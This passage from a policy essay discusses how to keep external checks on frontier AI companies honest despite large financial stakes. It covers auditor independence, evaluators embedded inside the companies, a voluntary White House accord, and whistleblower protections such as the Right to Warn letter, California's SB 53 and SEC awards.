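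US rules do more than ban financial auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the rules have required a listed company's independent directors to hire its auditor, and the audit firm to change the partner in charge every five years. The company still pays the auditor, however, and can replace it later.

Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry law both address the independence of AI auditors. A registry can exclude firms that are unqualified or have obvious conflicts. But if AI companies can pick any firm on the list, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Independence rules would be more effective if a public body assigned the auditors, as in Gujarat, or at least if a company needed permission to dismiss one.

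AI companies have offered checks of their own. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's prospectus still included the commitment at the end of October, but Mowshowitz described it as something the company was still going to do. He also read the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, since Anthropic thinks the rest of Amodei's plan needs the whole industry to take part.

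Embedded evaluators could see problems that an auditor who visits once a year would miss. They could look at unreleased models, talk to the staff and notice if a manager shortened a test. But they would depend on the company for access and work every day among people who stand to lose money from a delay. Over time, they might come to see the company's problems as its employees do.

The value of embedded evaluators would depend largely on what they could do after finding a danger. Anthropic could ignore them and release the model if they could only advise Amodei, but it would have to defend its decision openly if they could warn a regulator or the public without the company's permission. The $11.6 billion temptation would remain, but it would be much harder to give in to quietly.

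The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to AP. The accord may help the public notice that a company has no auditor, but a company facing a loss of billions could replace its auditor or leave the accord without breaking any law.

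### Protecting employees who speak

The other remedies depend on somebody learning about a danger, and employees are usually the first to learn of it. "Right to Warn", a June 2024 open letter from current and former AI employees, asked companies to end non-disparagement agreements and to promise not to punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned. It also asked for a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. If other channels had failed, critics could publish confidential information about risks without retaliation, but they would still have to protect trade secrets.

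The signatories said that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who reported that a lawful model was dangerous might have had no legal protection.

California has since written part of this into law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the employee each month what they are doing in response.

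A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law protects employees only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers an evaluator but probably not a billing engineer who discovers that a banned customer is using a model, though other California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, so it leaves out most of the protection the signatories wanted for people who go public.

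Federal protection is patchier. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. Employees can already report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who made it can receive 10% to 30% of the money.

Of these remedies, only an SEC whistleblower award can pay an employee enough to compete with a large stake. On a $100 million penalty, the award would be between $10 million and $30 million. But securities law protects investors from deception, so a company that tells them it is taking a terrible risk, as Anthropic arguably did when it warned them about human extinction, may have satisfied the SEC without making outsiders any safer.

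Laws against retaliation also can't protect an evaluator from losing money if her warning lowers the share price, or make colleagues forgive her for their own losses. These laws help most when an employee is already willing to lose that money and mainly fears losing her job.
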